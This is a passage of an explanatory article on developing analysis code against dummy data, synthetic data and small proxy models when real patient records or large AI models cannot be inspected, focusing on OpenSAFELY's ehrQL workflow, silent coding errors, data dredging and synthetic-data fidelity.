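# Writing analysis code without seeing the real data or model: dummy data and small proxy models

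## Why analysts write code for data and models they cannot see

Analysts usually look at the data as they write code, and check whether the output makes sense. They cannot do this with some medical records, tax files and AI models, either because the organisation that holds them (the custodian) will not let outsiders look, or because the data or model is too large for the outsiders' computers. Analysts then write and debug their code on a stand-in, such as a table of random values with the right column names or a small AI model that anyone can download. Once the code works on the stand-in, the custodian runs it on the real data or model. Health researchers and statistical offices have worked this way for years, and people who audit or study AI models have started doing so more recently.

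Code that works on dummy data or a small proxy model can give a wrong answer on the real data or model, with nobody in a position to notice. This risk depends on what the stand-in has in common with the real data or model, which varies a great deal.

### Why custodians keep the real thing

Removing names from medical records does not make them safe to share. The OpenSAFELY team, whose platform runs researchers' code on English patient records, treats records as potentially identifying even when they lack names, addresses and dates of birth. The team points out that someone could search a comprehensive set of records for publicly known facts about a celebrity and find that person's entire health history.

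Data can leak even when only vetted researchers receive copies. UK Biobank holds health data on more than 500,000 volunteers. In April 2026, it told them in *A message to our participants* that de-identified records it had made available to researchers at three academic institutions had been listed for sale on an Alibaba-owned consumer website in China. Alibaba removed the listings, apparently before any sale. UK Biobank then paused access for researchers generally (Times Higher Education, *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*, 2026). A month earlier, the Guardian had apparently re-identified a participant in a different leaked UK Biobank dataset, according to Health Tech World's *UK private health records advertised for sale on Alibaba, government confirms*. *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* (Inoue and Viberg Johansson, 2026) identifies the core of the case as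 the movement of data after approval, which prior vetting cannot control.

One response is the trusted research environment, a controlled computing facility where researchers analyse sensitive data and can take out only checked results. Many of these facilities still let approved researchers see the records. Under a stricter arrangement, called code-to-data, researchers have no access to the data and instead send their code to be run where the data is stored.

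AI companies restrict access to their models for other reasons. A language model is a very large file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file can run the model, alter it or train the safeguards out of it. The file is also expensive to make. Even when a developer publishes the file, a university group may lack the hardware to load it.

In all of these cases the analyst cannot look at the real data or model, try code on it and correct the mistakes. Someone with the data open will notice that forty patients are 999 years old, work out that 999 means "not recorded", and quickly fix the code. In *Developing and Publishing Code for Trusted Research Environments*, Chalstrey (2021) recommended that researchers consider writing their code outside the secure facility, where the programming tools are better and publishing the code takes fewer steps. Chalstrey also named a disadvantage, which is that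 code is hard to write without access to the data it has to run on.

An analyst who can look at the real data and retry can also drop awkward data points or swap variables until the result fits the hypothesis. Van Kesteren (2024), in *To democratize research with sensitive data*, credits blind development with making this harder, because the script is written in the open on artificial data and run only once on the real data. But a single run also takes away the chance to correct an honest mistake.

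### The common procedure

The details differ from one custodian to the next, but the sequence is much the same.

1. The custodian publishes a description of the real thing (for a dataset: the columns, their types, the permitted codes) together with a stand-in that has the same structure.
2. The analyst writes code against the stand-in and corrects it until it runs to the end.
3. The analyst submits the code, and the custodian may review it.
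4. The custodian's computers run the code on the real thing.
5. Someone checks the output for anything that could give away protected information, and releases what passes.

A small laboratory can do this without special infrastructure. In the DataLad Handbook's example, *Collaborations on sensitive data with remote analyses*, a lab shares an artificial dataset with its collaborators, who use its file names and layout to develop a script. The lab reviews the script, replaces the artificial data with the original, runs the script and returns aggregated results. OpenSAFELY does the same at national scale. NNsight, a software library for experiments on neural networks, lets researchers test an experiment on their own machine before sending it to a large model elsewhere.

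Dummy data and the analysis code written with it both depend on the published description of the real data. If the codebook leaves out a category that clerks used, dummy data built from the codebook will lack it too. The analyst's code will first encounter the category in the real run, and the analyst may not notice it even then.

### Kinds of stand-in

The vocabulary is a mess. Some writers apply "synthetic data" to anything artificial. Turner, Stoel and de Wolf (2026), in *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics*, reserve the term for data from a statistical model fitted to individual real records, because only then does the data carry both the detail and the privacy risk that people associate with the word. On that narrower usage:

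- **Dummy data** are randomly generated records with the structure of the real data, made without using the real records. A column of ages might hold whole numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 100.
- **Synthetic data** are artificial records drawn from a statistical model fitted to the real ones.
- **Fidelity** is how closely synthetic data reproduce the distributions and relationships of the real data.

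Low-fidelity synthetic data keep little beyond structure and the distribution of each variable taken alone. Suppose the real records have $k$ columns with joint distribution $p(x_1, \dots, x_k)$. The simplest low-fidelity method samples each column separately, which amounts to drawing from

$$p_1(x_1)\, p_2(x_2) \cdots p_k(x_k).$$

In low-fidelity synthetic data, each column looks right on its own, but the relationships between columns are lost. If 15% of all patients smoke but 40% of lung patients do, about 15% of the artificial lung patients will smoke. Raab, McCall and Cavin point out in *Four checks for low-fidelity synthetic data* that when date of diagnosis and date of death are separate columns, some artificial patients are diagnosed after they die. They recommend replacing the date of death with length of survival before generating the data.

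The more closely artificial data resembles the real data, the less it protects privacy. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) describes this trade-off with a six-level scale. ONS uses "synthetic" more broadly than Turner and colleagues do. Data at the two lowest levels of its scale is based only on published descriptions and is dummy data in the sense above.

| Level on the ONS scale | What the data keep | Suitable use | Disclosure risk |
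|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Variable names and types | Very basic code testing | None |
| Valid | Also plausible combinations within a record (no employed infants), with missing-value codes and errors | Advanced code testing | Minimal |
| Plausible | Also the distribution of each variable, where possible | Extended code testing | Non-negligible |
| Multivariate plausible | Also some relationships, loosely | Teaching, trying out methods | High |
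| Multivariate detailed | Relationships more closely, including small areas and households | Teaching, trying out methods | Very high |
| Replica | Joint distributions, patterns of missing values, local geography | Replacing the real data | Extremely high |

Synthetic data do not always fit one level of the ladder. Sampling each column separately reproduces that column's real distribution, as at the "plausible" level, but the resulting data can contain employed infants, which the level below rules out. Low-fidelity data can also pose a privacy risk. Raab and colleagues note that if one column contains a single person's exact income, anyone who knows that income will conclude that the person is in the file.

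**Mock data** is the term used in PySyft, software for analysing data that the analyst is not allowed to see. *Datasets & Assets (.datasets)*, part of the documentation from PySyft's developer, OpenMined, requires only that mock data share the private data's schema (its columns and types) and contain nothing sensitive. The data owner decides how realistic to make the mock data, so an analyst can infer very little from the label about where they fall on the ONS scale. Turner and colleagues would drop the term because "mock" and "fake" suggest data made up to mislead.

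A **proxy model** is an openly available AI model, usually smaller, on which a researcher develops an experiment before running it on the **target model**, the larger or restricted model that the experiment is meant to study. The proxy is not derived from the target, so it reveals nothing private about it, but it has real regularities of its own, some of which the target may share. Nobody would mistake a correlation in dummy data for a discovery, but a result on a proxy model is true of that model, which makes it tempting to assume that it also holds for the target.

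### What researchers do inside a language model

A language model takes in a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. It calculates these probabilities using its weights, numbers that are set during training and do not change while the model is in use. Large models have many billions of weights.

The weights are organised in layers. The model first turns each word or fragment of the input into a list of numbers, called a vector. The first layer computes a new vector for each position from these vectors, each later layer does the same with the previous layer's output, and the model computes the probabilities from the last vector. The numbers computed along the way are called activations and, unlike the weights, they change with each input.

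Interpretability researchers try to work out from these numbers how a model arrives at its output. At its simplest, an experiment reads activations: the researcher runs a few thousand sentences through the model and saves the vector $h$ that a chosen layer produces for each. The researcher may then train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict some property of the sentence (whether it is true, for instance) from $h$ alone. A common form is

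$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the researcher fits $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples. If the probe does well on sentences it was not fitted to, the activations contain information about truth. The model might still make no use of it. To find out, the researcher carries out an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations during a run: for example, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ for some chosen direction $v$ and strength $\alpha$, letting the remaining layers finish, and looking at how the output changes.

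All of this requires access to the inside of the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can read and change the model's activations. With a closed model, outsiders send text to the company's servers and get back text, sometimes with a few probabilities. They cannot run a probe or an intervention unless the company gives them access.

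### Three questions for every case

Whatever the stand-in, an analyst who has finished testing on it wants to know three things about the code:

- Does it run?
- Does it compute what the analyst intended?
- Is it the right analysis for the real data or model?

Stand-ins are most useful for checking whether code runs. A misspelled column name or a sum over a text column stops the program with an error whether the values are random or real. But the structure has to match the real data. Raab and colleagues ask that the artificial data reproduce variable names and category labels, and that a column contain missing values if and only if the real one does.

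Code that runs can still compute the wrong thing. Suppose a clinical trial's file marks usual care as 1 and a new treatment as 2, and the analyst wants a variable that equals 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest:

`treated = 2 - arm`

The line runs without an error message but reverses every patient's label (the correct version is `arm - 1`). This is a silent error, in which code finishes but computes something other than what the analyst intended.

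Almost exactly this happened in a trial of a self-management programme for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. In their retraction notice, which FlowingData quoted in *Study retracted after finding a mistaken recoding of the data* (2019), the investigators traced the error to a step that converted the group codes from "1, 2" to "0, 1". They had reported that the programme reduced hospital admissions and emergency visits. In the corrected analysis, which NEJM Journal Watch summarised, patients in the programme averaged 1.4 such events over six months, against 0.7 under usual care. The investigators were working on their own data, so being able to see the real records does not guarantee correct code either.

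Silent errors are hard to find because no general test exists for them. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied the software that most AI research runs on. They observe that a crash is recognizable in any program, but the correct output depends on what the function is for, so a tester has to design the check case by case. Of the 31 silent bugs they found in PyTorch, a widely used library, 74% had been there for more than three years.

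Analysts usually guard against mistakes by comparing the output with something already known, and a stand-in can make this easier or harder. *When randomisation goes horribly wrong* (Yelland, Lange and colleagues, 2025) advises trial statisticians to report a measure that must differ between the groups, such as blood ferritin in a trial of iron supplements. If the untreated group has higher ferritin, someone has swapped the labels. This check is useless on dummy data, because ferritin will be about the same in both groups whether or not the labels are swapped.

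Random data can expose some other faults better than real data, because the analyst knows the right answer in advance. In June 2026 the editors of *PLOS One* published *Retraction* (2026), withdrawing a 2019 paper by Islam and colleagues on a US hospital policy because a coding error had led to a wrong p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. When the error was corrected, the reported causal relation disappeared. A programmer can test such a calculation by running it on many random datasets that contain no effect. About one in twenty should give a p-value below 0.05, and a very different rate suggests a bug. The editors did not describe the error, so it is unclear whether this test would have caught it.

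Code that works correctly on a small proxy model can give wrong results on the target model without raising an error. For example, the smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, while Llama 3.1 405B has 126. Code that reads layer 6 to sample the middle of the network does so in GPT-2. In Llama, the same code still runs but reads a layer very near the input.

Code without bugs can still be the wrong analysis for the real data or model. For example, a script that discards incomplete records may work as its author intended but give misleading results if the sickest patients are the ones with gaps in their records. An analyst can't detect this problem with dummy data. OpenSAFELY's documentation page *What is dummy data?* cautions that dummy data are often cleaner than real data and may lack patterns such as comorbidity, the tendency of diseases to occur together. A small proxy model gives some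 evidence of whether the analysis is suitable, because it is a real model, but it may lack the ability that the researcher wants to study in the large one.

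## OpenSAFELY: analysing patient records through random dummy data

OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse the GP records of nearly everyone in England without seeing any one patient's record. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science and its partners built it for NHS England during the COVID-19 pandemic. The records stay in the data centres of TPP and EMIS, two companies that supply record systems to GP practices, and the researchers' code runs there. Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenSAFELY* that the records cover more than 99% of the population.

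Researchers first test their code on dummy data. When the code runs on the real records, they see only its output, such as tables and graphs.

### One study from start to finish

A study starts with a dataset definition, a short program that specifies which patients to include and what to record about each. Researchers write it in ehrQL, a query language that the OpenSAFELY team designed for health records and released in December 2023. Around 65 projects had used it by August 2025, according to the Bennett Institute's *Understanding ehrQL feature usage in OpenSAFELY for health research* (2025).

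The example in OpenSAFELY's *Running ehrQL* finds each patient's most recent asthma prescription. It selects everyone born on or before 31 December 1999 and then, for each of these patients:

1. takes the table of prescriptions and keeps the rows that carry one of two asthma-medicine codes (`where`);
2. sorts those rows by date (`sort_by`);
3. keeps the last one (`last_for_patient`);
4. copies its date and code into two columns of the output.

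Every ehrQL dataset has exactly one row per patient. The Bennett Institute's *How (and why) we work with patient-level data in OpenSAFELY* (2026) gives the example of a patient with three prescriptions for atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug. The patient's row can include the dates of the first and last prescriptions and a count of three, but the prescriptions cannot each have their own row. The rule keeps studies from extracting more sensitive detail than they need. It also makes researchers spell out in the definition how they reduce many events to one value, so others can read and test that step.

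The researcher tests the definition on their own computer, where ehrQL uses dummy data. On the tutorial's sample tables, the asthma query returns eight patients. Four have a date and a code, and the other four have blanks because the tables contain no asthma prescription for them. A typo such as `dat` for `date` stops the program with an error message that points to the faulty line.

The researcher then writes analysis scripts in R, Python or Stata that read this dataset. The tutorial's only script counts the rows and writes a sentence giving the number of patients. A real study would fit statistical models and draw graphs.

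The file `project.yaml` lists the steps, which OpenSAFELY calls actions, and the earlier outputs that each one needs. It also gives every output a sensitivity label. The asthma dataset has a row for each patient, so it is labelled "highly sensitive" and the researcher never sees the real version. The patient count is "moderately sensitive", so the researcher can look at it inside the secure environment.

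Each time the researcher uploads code to GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, an automatic test runs the whole pipeline on dummy data. GitHub stops any test after six hours, which is too short for the largest projects. OpenSAFELY's *Controlling which of your project’s actions run in the Github tests* (2025) therefore introduced an option to test only selected actions. The automatic test then doesn't check the others.

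These tests use the same versions of the programming languages and libraries as the secure server, which removes a common reason for code to fail on someone else's machine. Nab and colleagues cite a review of code from more than 2,000 studies in a public archive, which found that 74% of the R files stopped with an error, and that 56% still failed after fixes to things like file paths and missing libraries.

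When the tests pass, the researcher uses OpenSAFELY's public jobs site to select and submit the actions to run. This requires an approved project. The server runs the actions on the real records and puts the results in Airlock, a viewer inside the secure environment. For the asthma study, the researcher would see the same sentence as before, presumably with a number in the tens of millions.

Before a researcher can take a result out, at least two trained people check that it could not reveal anything about an individual. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports that checkers finished 91% of reviews within seven days and 49% within two. NHS England must also approve publication.

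### Three ways to supply dummy data

The documentation offers three sources of dummy data, and they test different parts of the code.

By default, ehrQL generates a dummy dataset from the definition. Researchers can use it to check whether the definition runs and whether the analysis scripts can read the output. It is little help in checking whether the definition selects the right people, because ehrQL makes up patients who fit it.

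OpenSAFELY's tutorial *Generate a dummy dataset* contains an example of this, probably unintended. It describes its query as finding patients aged between 18 and 80, and invites the reader to confirm that all ten generated patients fall in that range, which they do. But the query selects only patients older than 18 and younger than 80, so it leaves out anyone who is exactly 18 or 80. A researcher who wanted to include 18-year-olds could generate thousands of patients without discovering the mistake, since none of them would be 18.

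Researchers can instead supply their own dummy dataset, a file that replaces the query's output. OpenSAFELY's *How to use dummy data in an ehrQL dataset definition* explains that ehrQL checks the file's column names, data types and categories. The analysis scripts then run on the file. This is a good way to test the scripts because the researcher can build in a known answer. For example, they could make the treated patients live two years longer and check whether the script finds that difference. The file cannot reveal a mistake in how the query selects prescriptions, because its rows never went through the query.

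A hand-made dataset can also lack the blank values found in real records. The documentation's example for the asthma query has five patients, all with an asthma prescription. A script that cannot handle blanks would work on this file but fail on the real records, where most people have never had asthma medicine.

Writing such a file by hand is tedious, so the documentation suggests generating one with ehrQL and then editing it. Editing it in Excel is risky because, as Nab and colleagues warn, Excel converts long clinical codes into a number format that can turn their last digits into zeros. The codes in the asthma query have 17 digits and Excel keeps 15, so 39113311000001107 would become 39113311000001100, and a script searching for the original code would no longer find it.

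The third option is for researchers to supply their own dummy tables, which stand in for the database itself. ehrQL runs the query on them, so this is the only one of the three that can check the query against an answer the researcher has worked out independently. Suppose a researcher gives an invented patient three prescriptions:

| Date | Medicine |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | Asthma |
| June 2021 | Asthma |
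| January 2022 | Antibiotic |

The asthma query should return June 2021. If it returns March 2019, the researcher has taken the first prescription instead of the last. If it returns January 2022, the filter for asthma codes is missing or broken. All three versions of the query would run without an error message. Adding one 18-year-old to the tables would similarly answer the question about the age range.

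A test only covers the cases the researcher thinks to include. Someone who overlooked the 18-year-olds when writing the query may overlook them again when writing the test.

### Why ehrQL is a restricted language

The OpenSAFELY team designed its own query language rather than use SQL, a general query language that most databases understand and many analysts know. One of the reasons the team gives is dummy data.

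To generate useful dummy data, a program has to work out from the query what kind of patient would satisfy it. If it filled the tables at random, a query for women over 70 with two particular diagnoses might return nobody, and the analysis scripts would have nothing to run on. The Bennett Institute's *Why ehrQL?* says such a program is challenging to write even for ehrQL, and perhaps impossible for a language as general as SQL. The task is manageable for ehrQL because the language is only used to collect facts and events about individuals, while researchers do the statistics in R, Python or Stata.

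Even so, a complicated definition can make the generator very slow or prevent it from producing as many patients as the researcher asked for.

An earlier tool, cohort-extractor, relied on researchers to specify the distribution they expected for each variable in the dummy data. In OpenSAFELY's walkthrough of the tool, the researcher splits 10,000 dummy patients for a study of NHS regions between three made-up regions in the proportions 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, with the region missing for 1%. A careful researcher could make this data fairly realistic, but it could only reflect what the researcher already believed.

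The dummy data could also contradict the researcher's own query, because cohort-extractor did not apply the rule for selecting patients when it made the data. OpenSAFELY's *Overview* describes a study that excludes everyone without a recorded sex. If the researcher had stated that sex would be present for 95% of patients, 5% of the dummy patients would have no recorded sex, although the real dataset could not contain such patients. ehrQL takes the selection rule into account, so this mismatch should no longer arise. OpenSAFELY has since discontinued cohort-extractor.

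### Where dummy data and real records differ

The generated dummy data has the right columns and types and follows the logic of the dataset definition. OpenSAFELY's *Limitations of native ehrQL dummy data* and other documentation pages list ways it still differs from the real records.

| | Generated dummy data | Real records |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | Ten, unless the researcher asks for more | Up to tens of millions |
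| Clinical codes that the query does not specify | Random numbers in a valid format | Codes with a clinical meaning |
| Address dates | Start before they end, and fall within the patient's lifetime | May start before birth or end before they start |
| Obesity and diabetes | Unrelated | Correlated |
| Statin prescriptions | No more common at older ages | More common in people over 50 |
| COVID-19 vaccinations | Can fall before 2020 | Should start in 2020, apart from recording errors |

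Some of these differences cause false alarms. If a query asks for the code of each patient's first clinical event without saying which codes to look for, the generator fills the column with random codes. A script that groups patients by diagnosis will then find no matches, even if it would work on real records. The researcher can avoid this by putting real codes into dummy tables.

It is worse when code works on the dummy data but goes wrong on the real records. A script that calculates how long each patient lived at an address will give sensible answers on generated data. On real records, some of the answers may be negative, and an average over all patients would include them without raising an error.

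More plausible dummy data can hide this kind of problem. OpenSAFELY's *Context added to dummy data generation for several tables in ehrQL* announced that the generator would put related dates in their expected order, so that a hospital discharge never comes before the admission. Researchers therefore don't spend time on faults that exist only in the dummy data, but they also no longer see the occasional reversed pair of dates, which would have forced them to decide how to handle one.

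A sample of ten patients can easily miss a whole category. The ten patients in the tutorial include three men, three intersex people and four whose sex is unknown, but no women, so a script that crashed on female patients would pass the test. Running the test again would not help, because ehrQL produces the same patients each time from the same definition. This helps with debugging, since the data stays fixed while the researcher changes the code. To try other cases, the researcher has to ask for more patients or supply their own dummy data.

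The columns can also come in a different order on the real database. OpenSAFELY's *The project pipeline* therefore advises researchers to refer to columns by name. Suppose a script uses "column 4" to mean systolic blood pressure, but on the real database column 4 is diastolic. Both are numbers in a similar range, so the script would finish and report the wrong measurement.

The same page also describes a problem unrelated to the realism of the data. The pipeline saves time by reusing results from earlier steps, so if a researcher changes the asthma study's birth-date limit and reruns only the counting script, the script will count the patients in the old dataset. The researcher has to rerun the extraction too.

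### Finding out what the real records look like

Dummy data doesn't show the quality of the real records, so researchers check it by running code that summarises those records. The Bennett Institute's *Messy Data to Meaningful Insights* recommends checking how many values are missing and for whom, whether the distributions look plausible, whether variables relate to each other as expected and whether recording changed over time. For example, a histogram will show a body mass index of 200 without identifying the patient, and a table of pregnancy against age will show whether any 80-year-olds are recorded as pregnant.

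Researchers can plan for gaps in the real data that they already know about. For example, about one person in five has no ethnicity in their GP record, and the diagnosis fields for outpatient appointments are mostly empty because of how the NHS pays for that care. OpenSAFELY also replaces some placeholder values, such as the date 9999-12-31 where no date exists, before researchers use the data. Cohort-extractor left placeholders unchanged, and it entered a zero when it found no matching record for a numerical variable, which could lower an average.

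Some teams publish short reports on a single data source, such as *A comprehensive high cost drugs dataset from the NHS in England*. Blind development at OpenSAFELY depends partly on a few people who can see the underlying tables. According to the data statement in *Factors associated with severe COVID-19 in immunocompromised subgroups in England*, some Bennett Institute developers and lead researchers with NHS England contracts have access to the pseudonymised tables, as needed to develop the tools.

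When a job fails on the real records, the researcher can read its log, the text the program printed as it ran. OpenSAFELY's *Log File Security Policy* limits this to the last 10 kilobytes, typically a few hundred lines. It also bans commands that print patient rows, even though looking at the first ten rows of a table is often the quickest way to see what went wrong. If a script fails because a column of numbers contains text, the researcher cannot print the offending entries, but can write code to count them, submit it, wait for the result and try again.

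The public sees much less. One page on the jobs site, OpenSAFELY's *Job request*, lists three actions that failed in a run lasting 3 minutes and 20 seconds. For each, it gives the action's name and the message "Job exited with an error". It also identifies the version of the code that ran, but it doesn't show what in the real data, if anything, caused the failure.

No published figure appears to exist for how often jobs fail on the real records after working on dummy data, or for how many runs a study needs. OpenSAFELY's public *Event log* gives some idea. For 4 to 12 September 2025, it lists 25 requests, of which 13 succeeded, 11 failed and one was still running. In a list of 25 requests from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine in October 2022, 9 failed.

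These numbers are too small and ambiguous to serve as a failure rate. A request counts as failed if any part of it fails, so the 11 failures include one in which 222 of 224 jobs finished and six in which none did. The log does not show whether a failure came from a mismatch between dummy and real data, an ordinary bug or a server problem. Still, failures on the real records are clearly routine, even though researchers are supposed to get their code working on dummy data first.

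Most researchers seem to recover quickly. In a study of winter pressures on GP services, only one of the 68 jobs submitted on the morning of 4 September finished. A second attempt with one job that evening also failed. The next day a single job succeeded, and then a batch of 62. In June 2026, OpenSAFELY's jobs site showed a pregnancy study that failed at 15:24 and succeeded at 17:49.

These failures were all visible because the code stopped. If a script ran to the end with its treatment groups reversed, the log would list it as "Succeeded".

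### Why OpenSAFELY does not use synthetic data

Synthetic data fitted to the real records would remove some of these problems. Even a low-fidelity version would have roughly the right share of women and of patients with no recorded ethnicity. Nab and colleagues reject it on privacy grounds. They want dummy data generated without using the real records, so that it cannot reveal anything about them.

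This also makes the code easier to share. In other secure facilities, where researchers write code next to the data, someone has to check every script for patient information before it leaves. OpenSAFELY's researchers write their code outside, using random dummy data, so they can publish it without that check. Anyone can then download a study's code, generate dummy data and run the whole analysis. They won't reproduce the study's results, but they can see that the code works and follow what it does.

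Nab and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks. One is that solving problems and developing code can be harder and slower when researchers cannot interact with the data. OpenSAFELY tries to make up for this with shared, reusable tools and code, and with experienced users, known as co-pilots, who help newcomers.

The other drawback is that researchers cannot use dummy data to judge whether a study is feasible. The generator builds patients to fit the query, so it will normally supply ten people with an extremely rare disease as readily as ten people with asthma. A researcher could write and test an entire analysis before finding out that only a dozen patients in England qualify. Researchers can check this by submitting a simple count before writing anything else, but only after the project has approval. By then they have already designed the study and applied for access.

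### Does working blind prevent data dredging?

Data dredging means trying many analyses on the same data until one gives an attractive result. Suppose there is no real effect and a researcher runs $m$ independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^m,$$

which is about 23% for five tests and 64% for twenty. If the researcher reports only the test that "worked", readers have no way to tell that it was probably luck.

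Nab and colleagues argue that OpenSAFELY discourages this, because researchers can run code on the real data only through the jobs site, which keeps a public log of every run. The Bennett Institute similarly claims that dummy data encourages researchers to start from a hypothesis and discourages changes partway through that could bias the findings.

The argument holds up to the first run on the real data. Researchers exploring real data can choose the age limit or outcome that gives the best result without realising it. Developing the analysis on dummy data prevents this, because the results are meaningless. Van Kesteren's argument for blind development, which assumes a single run on the real data, relies on this protection.

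But OpenSAFELY allows researchers more than one run. After the first, they can look at the results in Airlock, change the code and submit it again, so from the second run onwards they know the previous version's results. OpenSAFELY's guidance treats repeated runs as normal. The walkthrough for cohort-extractor ends its list of steps with "Repeat and iterate as necessary", and the *Jobs site* mentions that a workspace can be used to "experiment with an analytical technique".

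A researcher who wanted to try several versions of an analysis would not have to wait long between runs. OpenSAFELY's *Logs* for the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine show five requests from a study of two COVID-19 treatments within about an hour on 13 October 2022. The first two failed and the other three succeeded. Those three may have run different parts of the analysis, so they are not evidence of dredging.

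Researchers need second runs to correct mistakes and deal with messy data, so banning them would be unreasonable. The Bennett Institute's guidance on data checks recommends settling questions such as an upper age limit before seeing the real data, though it says this is not always possible or practical. But the change to the code is the same whether a researcher lowers the age limit after noticing some implausible 115-year-olds or because the result looked better.

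Researchers could separate the two by running the data checks first and the main comparison only after they had settled the cleaning rules. OpenSAFELY makes this fairly easy because each action can run on its own, but its documentation does not require it.

Writing code without seeing the real data also doesn't stop someone from planning data dredging. A researcher can use dummy data to write a script that tests twenty outcomes, submit it once, which the log would record as a single successful request, and then write a paper about the outcome with the lowest p-value.

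The public record, which a conventional study lacks, is a better safeguard against this than the dummy data. OpenSAFELY requires researchers to publish their code when they share results, and no later than 12 months after first running it on real data. A reader of the paper could open the script and find the other nineteen tests. If the researcher had instead made five attempts, the reader could look up all five runs and compare the code.

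To follow the trail, however, a reader would have to go through the code changes and guess why the researcher made them. The results of the discarded versions usually stay inside the secure environment, so the reader could not see whether they were less attractive. Rerunning the old code would require an approved project, and even then the numbers might not match, because OpenSAFELY rebuilds the TPP database every week.

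So the log probably deters some people, but how many is unknown. Nab and colleagues do not measure data dredging. One could measure it by comparing how often published analyses depart from protocols written in advance, in OpenSAFELY studies and in similar studies from other databases, but none of OpenSAFELY's published accounts reports such a comparison.

Nab and colleagues did measure code sharing. All 59 completed OpenSAFELY papers that they found on PubMed in January 2024 had public code, compared with fewer than 0.5% of papers in medicine and health. This shows that a platform can enforce a rule that journals and funders have struggled to establish, but it is not evidence that dummy data catches errors. A paper with its treatment groups reversed would still count towards the 59, although someone else might notice the mistake in its public code.

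## Research data centres: how realistic synthetic data needs to be

OpenSAFELY keeps its dummy data free of anything learned from real records, so a test file may contain no women. Some research data centres (also called trusted research environments) accept a little more risk and give researchers synthetic data to work on while their application for the real records is processed, which can take a long time.

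How realistic this data has to be depends on what the researchers do with it. In their 2025 proposal on low-fidelity data, Raab and colleagues distinguish three purposes:

1. Finding out what the real data contains and writing code for it. Data from the bottom of the fidelity scale is enough.
2. Planning the analysis by looking at relationships in the synthetic data. This needs the highest possible fidelity, because what researchers see at this stage can influence their final results.
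3. Teaching. This needs at least moderate fidelity, so that the data looks believable.

### Sampling each column separately

The simplest way to use the real records is to copy the distribution of each column and ignore everything else. NHS Digital's *Artificial data pilot* does this for three datasets from Hospital Episode Statistics, the national records of hospital care in England. (NHS Digital is now part of NHS England.) Each artificial dataset comes as a sample of 10,000 rows or a full version of a million. The process has four steps:

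1. A program counts how often each value occurs in each column of the real data. It drops identifiers such as patient numbers and suppresses small counts.
2. Staff review the resulting tables under the organisation's usual rules for publishing statistics.
3. A second program, which never touches the real data, fills in each field of each artificial record by drawing at random from the approved tables.
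4. The program tidies up, for example by swapping birth and death dates that are in the wrong order, and adds made-up patient numbers.

The tables show roughly how many patients are 49 and how many are female, but not how many are 49-year-old women. This makes the method easy to defend on privacy grounds, because the artificial records contain no information beyond the tables and reviewers can read everything that might leak.

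The artificial records are often absurd. NHS Digital gives the example of a five-year-old visiting the geriatrics department. Suppressing small counts also makes the data less useful for testing code, since a diagnosis that only three patients have will presumably be missing.

An invented example shows what happens to relationships. Suppose a custodian has records on 10,000 people, of whom 25% are obese and 8% have diabetes. Among the obese people, 16% have diabetes. If a program samples the two columns separately, the expected number of people with both conditions is

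$$10{,}000 \times 0.25 \times 0.08 = 200,$$

but the true number is $2{,}500 \times 0.16 = 400$.

| | Real records | Columns sampled separately (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Obese and diabetic | 400 | 200 |
| Obese only | 2,100 | 2,300 |
| Diabetic only | 400 | 600 |
| Neither | 7,100 | 6,900 |
| Diabetes rate among the obese | 16% | 8% |
| Diabetes rate among the rest | 5.3% | 8% |
| Relative risk | 3 | 1 |

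In the real records, obese people are three times as likely to have diabetes as everyone else. In the synthetic file they are no more likely to have it, although the totals for obesity and diabetes both match the real records exactly.

The synthetic file gives a relative risk of about 1 whether or not the groups are swapped so, as in the iron-supplement example, the analyst cannot use a known difference to catch a swap.

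The size of the file matters too. In the synthetic data, 2% of people have both conditions, so the chance that a file of ten rows contains none of them is

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82.$$

Code that deals with obese diabetics would therefore go untested four times out of five. Reproducing the relationship between the two conditions would not help much, because only 4% of real patients have both, and a ten-row file would still contain none of them about 66% of the time ($0.96^{10}$). A longer file helps far more. With 149 rows, the chance of including at least one such patient rises to 95%, even if the columns are independent.

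Adding rows to a synthetic dataset is not enough for rare conditions. If two conditions each affect one person in 1,000 and always occur together, a million real records would include about 1,000 people with both. A program that samples the columns separately would put both conditions in the same record about once in a million rows, and a million-row file would have a 37% chance of containing no such record.

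### Modelling the columns in sequence

To keep the relationships, a custodian can generate the columns one after another and let each depend on the ones before it. In the example, the program would first make 25% of the artificial people obese. It would then give diabetes to 16% of the obese people and 5.3% of the rest, which produces about 400 people with both conditions. With more columns, the program draws from

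$$p(x_1)\; p(x_2 \mid x_1)\; p(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) \cdots$$

Every joint distribution has this form, so in principle the method loses nothing. In practice the custodian has to estimate each factor from the real data, and a bad estimate can distort the result.

*Guidelines for Producing Useful Synthetic Data* (Raab, Nowok and Dibben, 2017) tests two ways of doing this on the 1901 Census of Scotland, using the records of 355,844 people in Midlothian, the county that includes Edinburgh. Scottish census records become public after 100 years, so the paper could show the real and synthetic data side by side.

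One method used standard regression formulas. The other used decision trees, which split people by yes-or-no questions (such as whether they are under 16) until those in each group are fairly similar. The program then draws each new value from the values of the real people in the matching group.

The first attempt with regression produced a few people aged almost 200, and more than 5,000 under-16s who were married or widowed. Raab and colleagues changed how the program handled age and added a rule that everyone under 16 must be single. This removed the child marriages, but the pattern for adults was still wrong. The table gives the percentage of each age group that was married. The figures for separate sampling are the overall share of married people in the census, because that method would give every age group the same share.

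| Age | 1901 census | Columns sampled separately | Regression with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| 10–19 | Under 1 | 31 | 8 |
| 20–29 | 34 | 31 | 33 |
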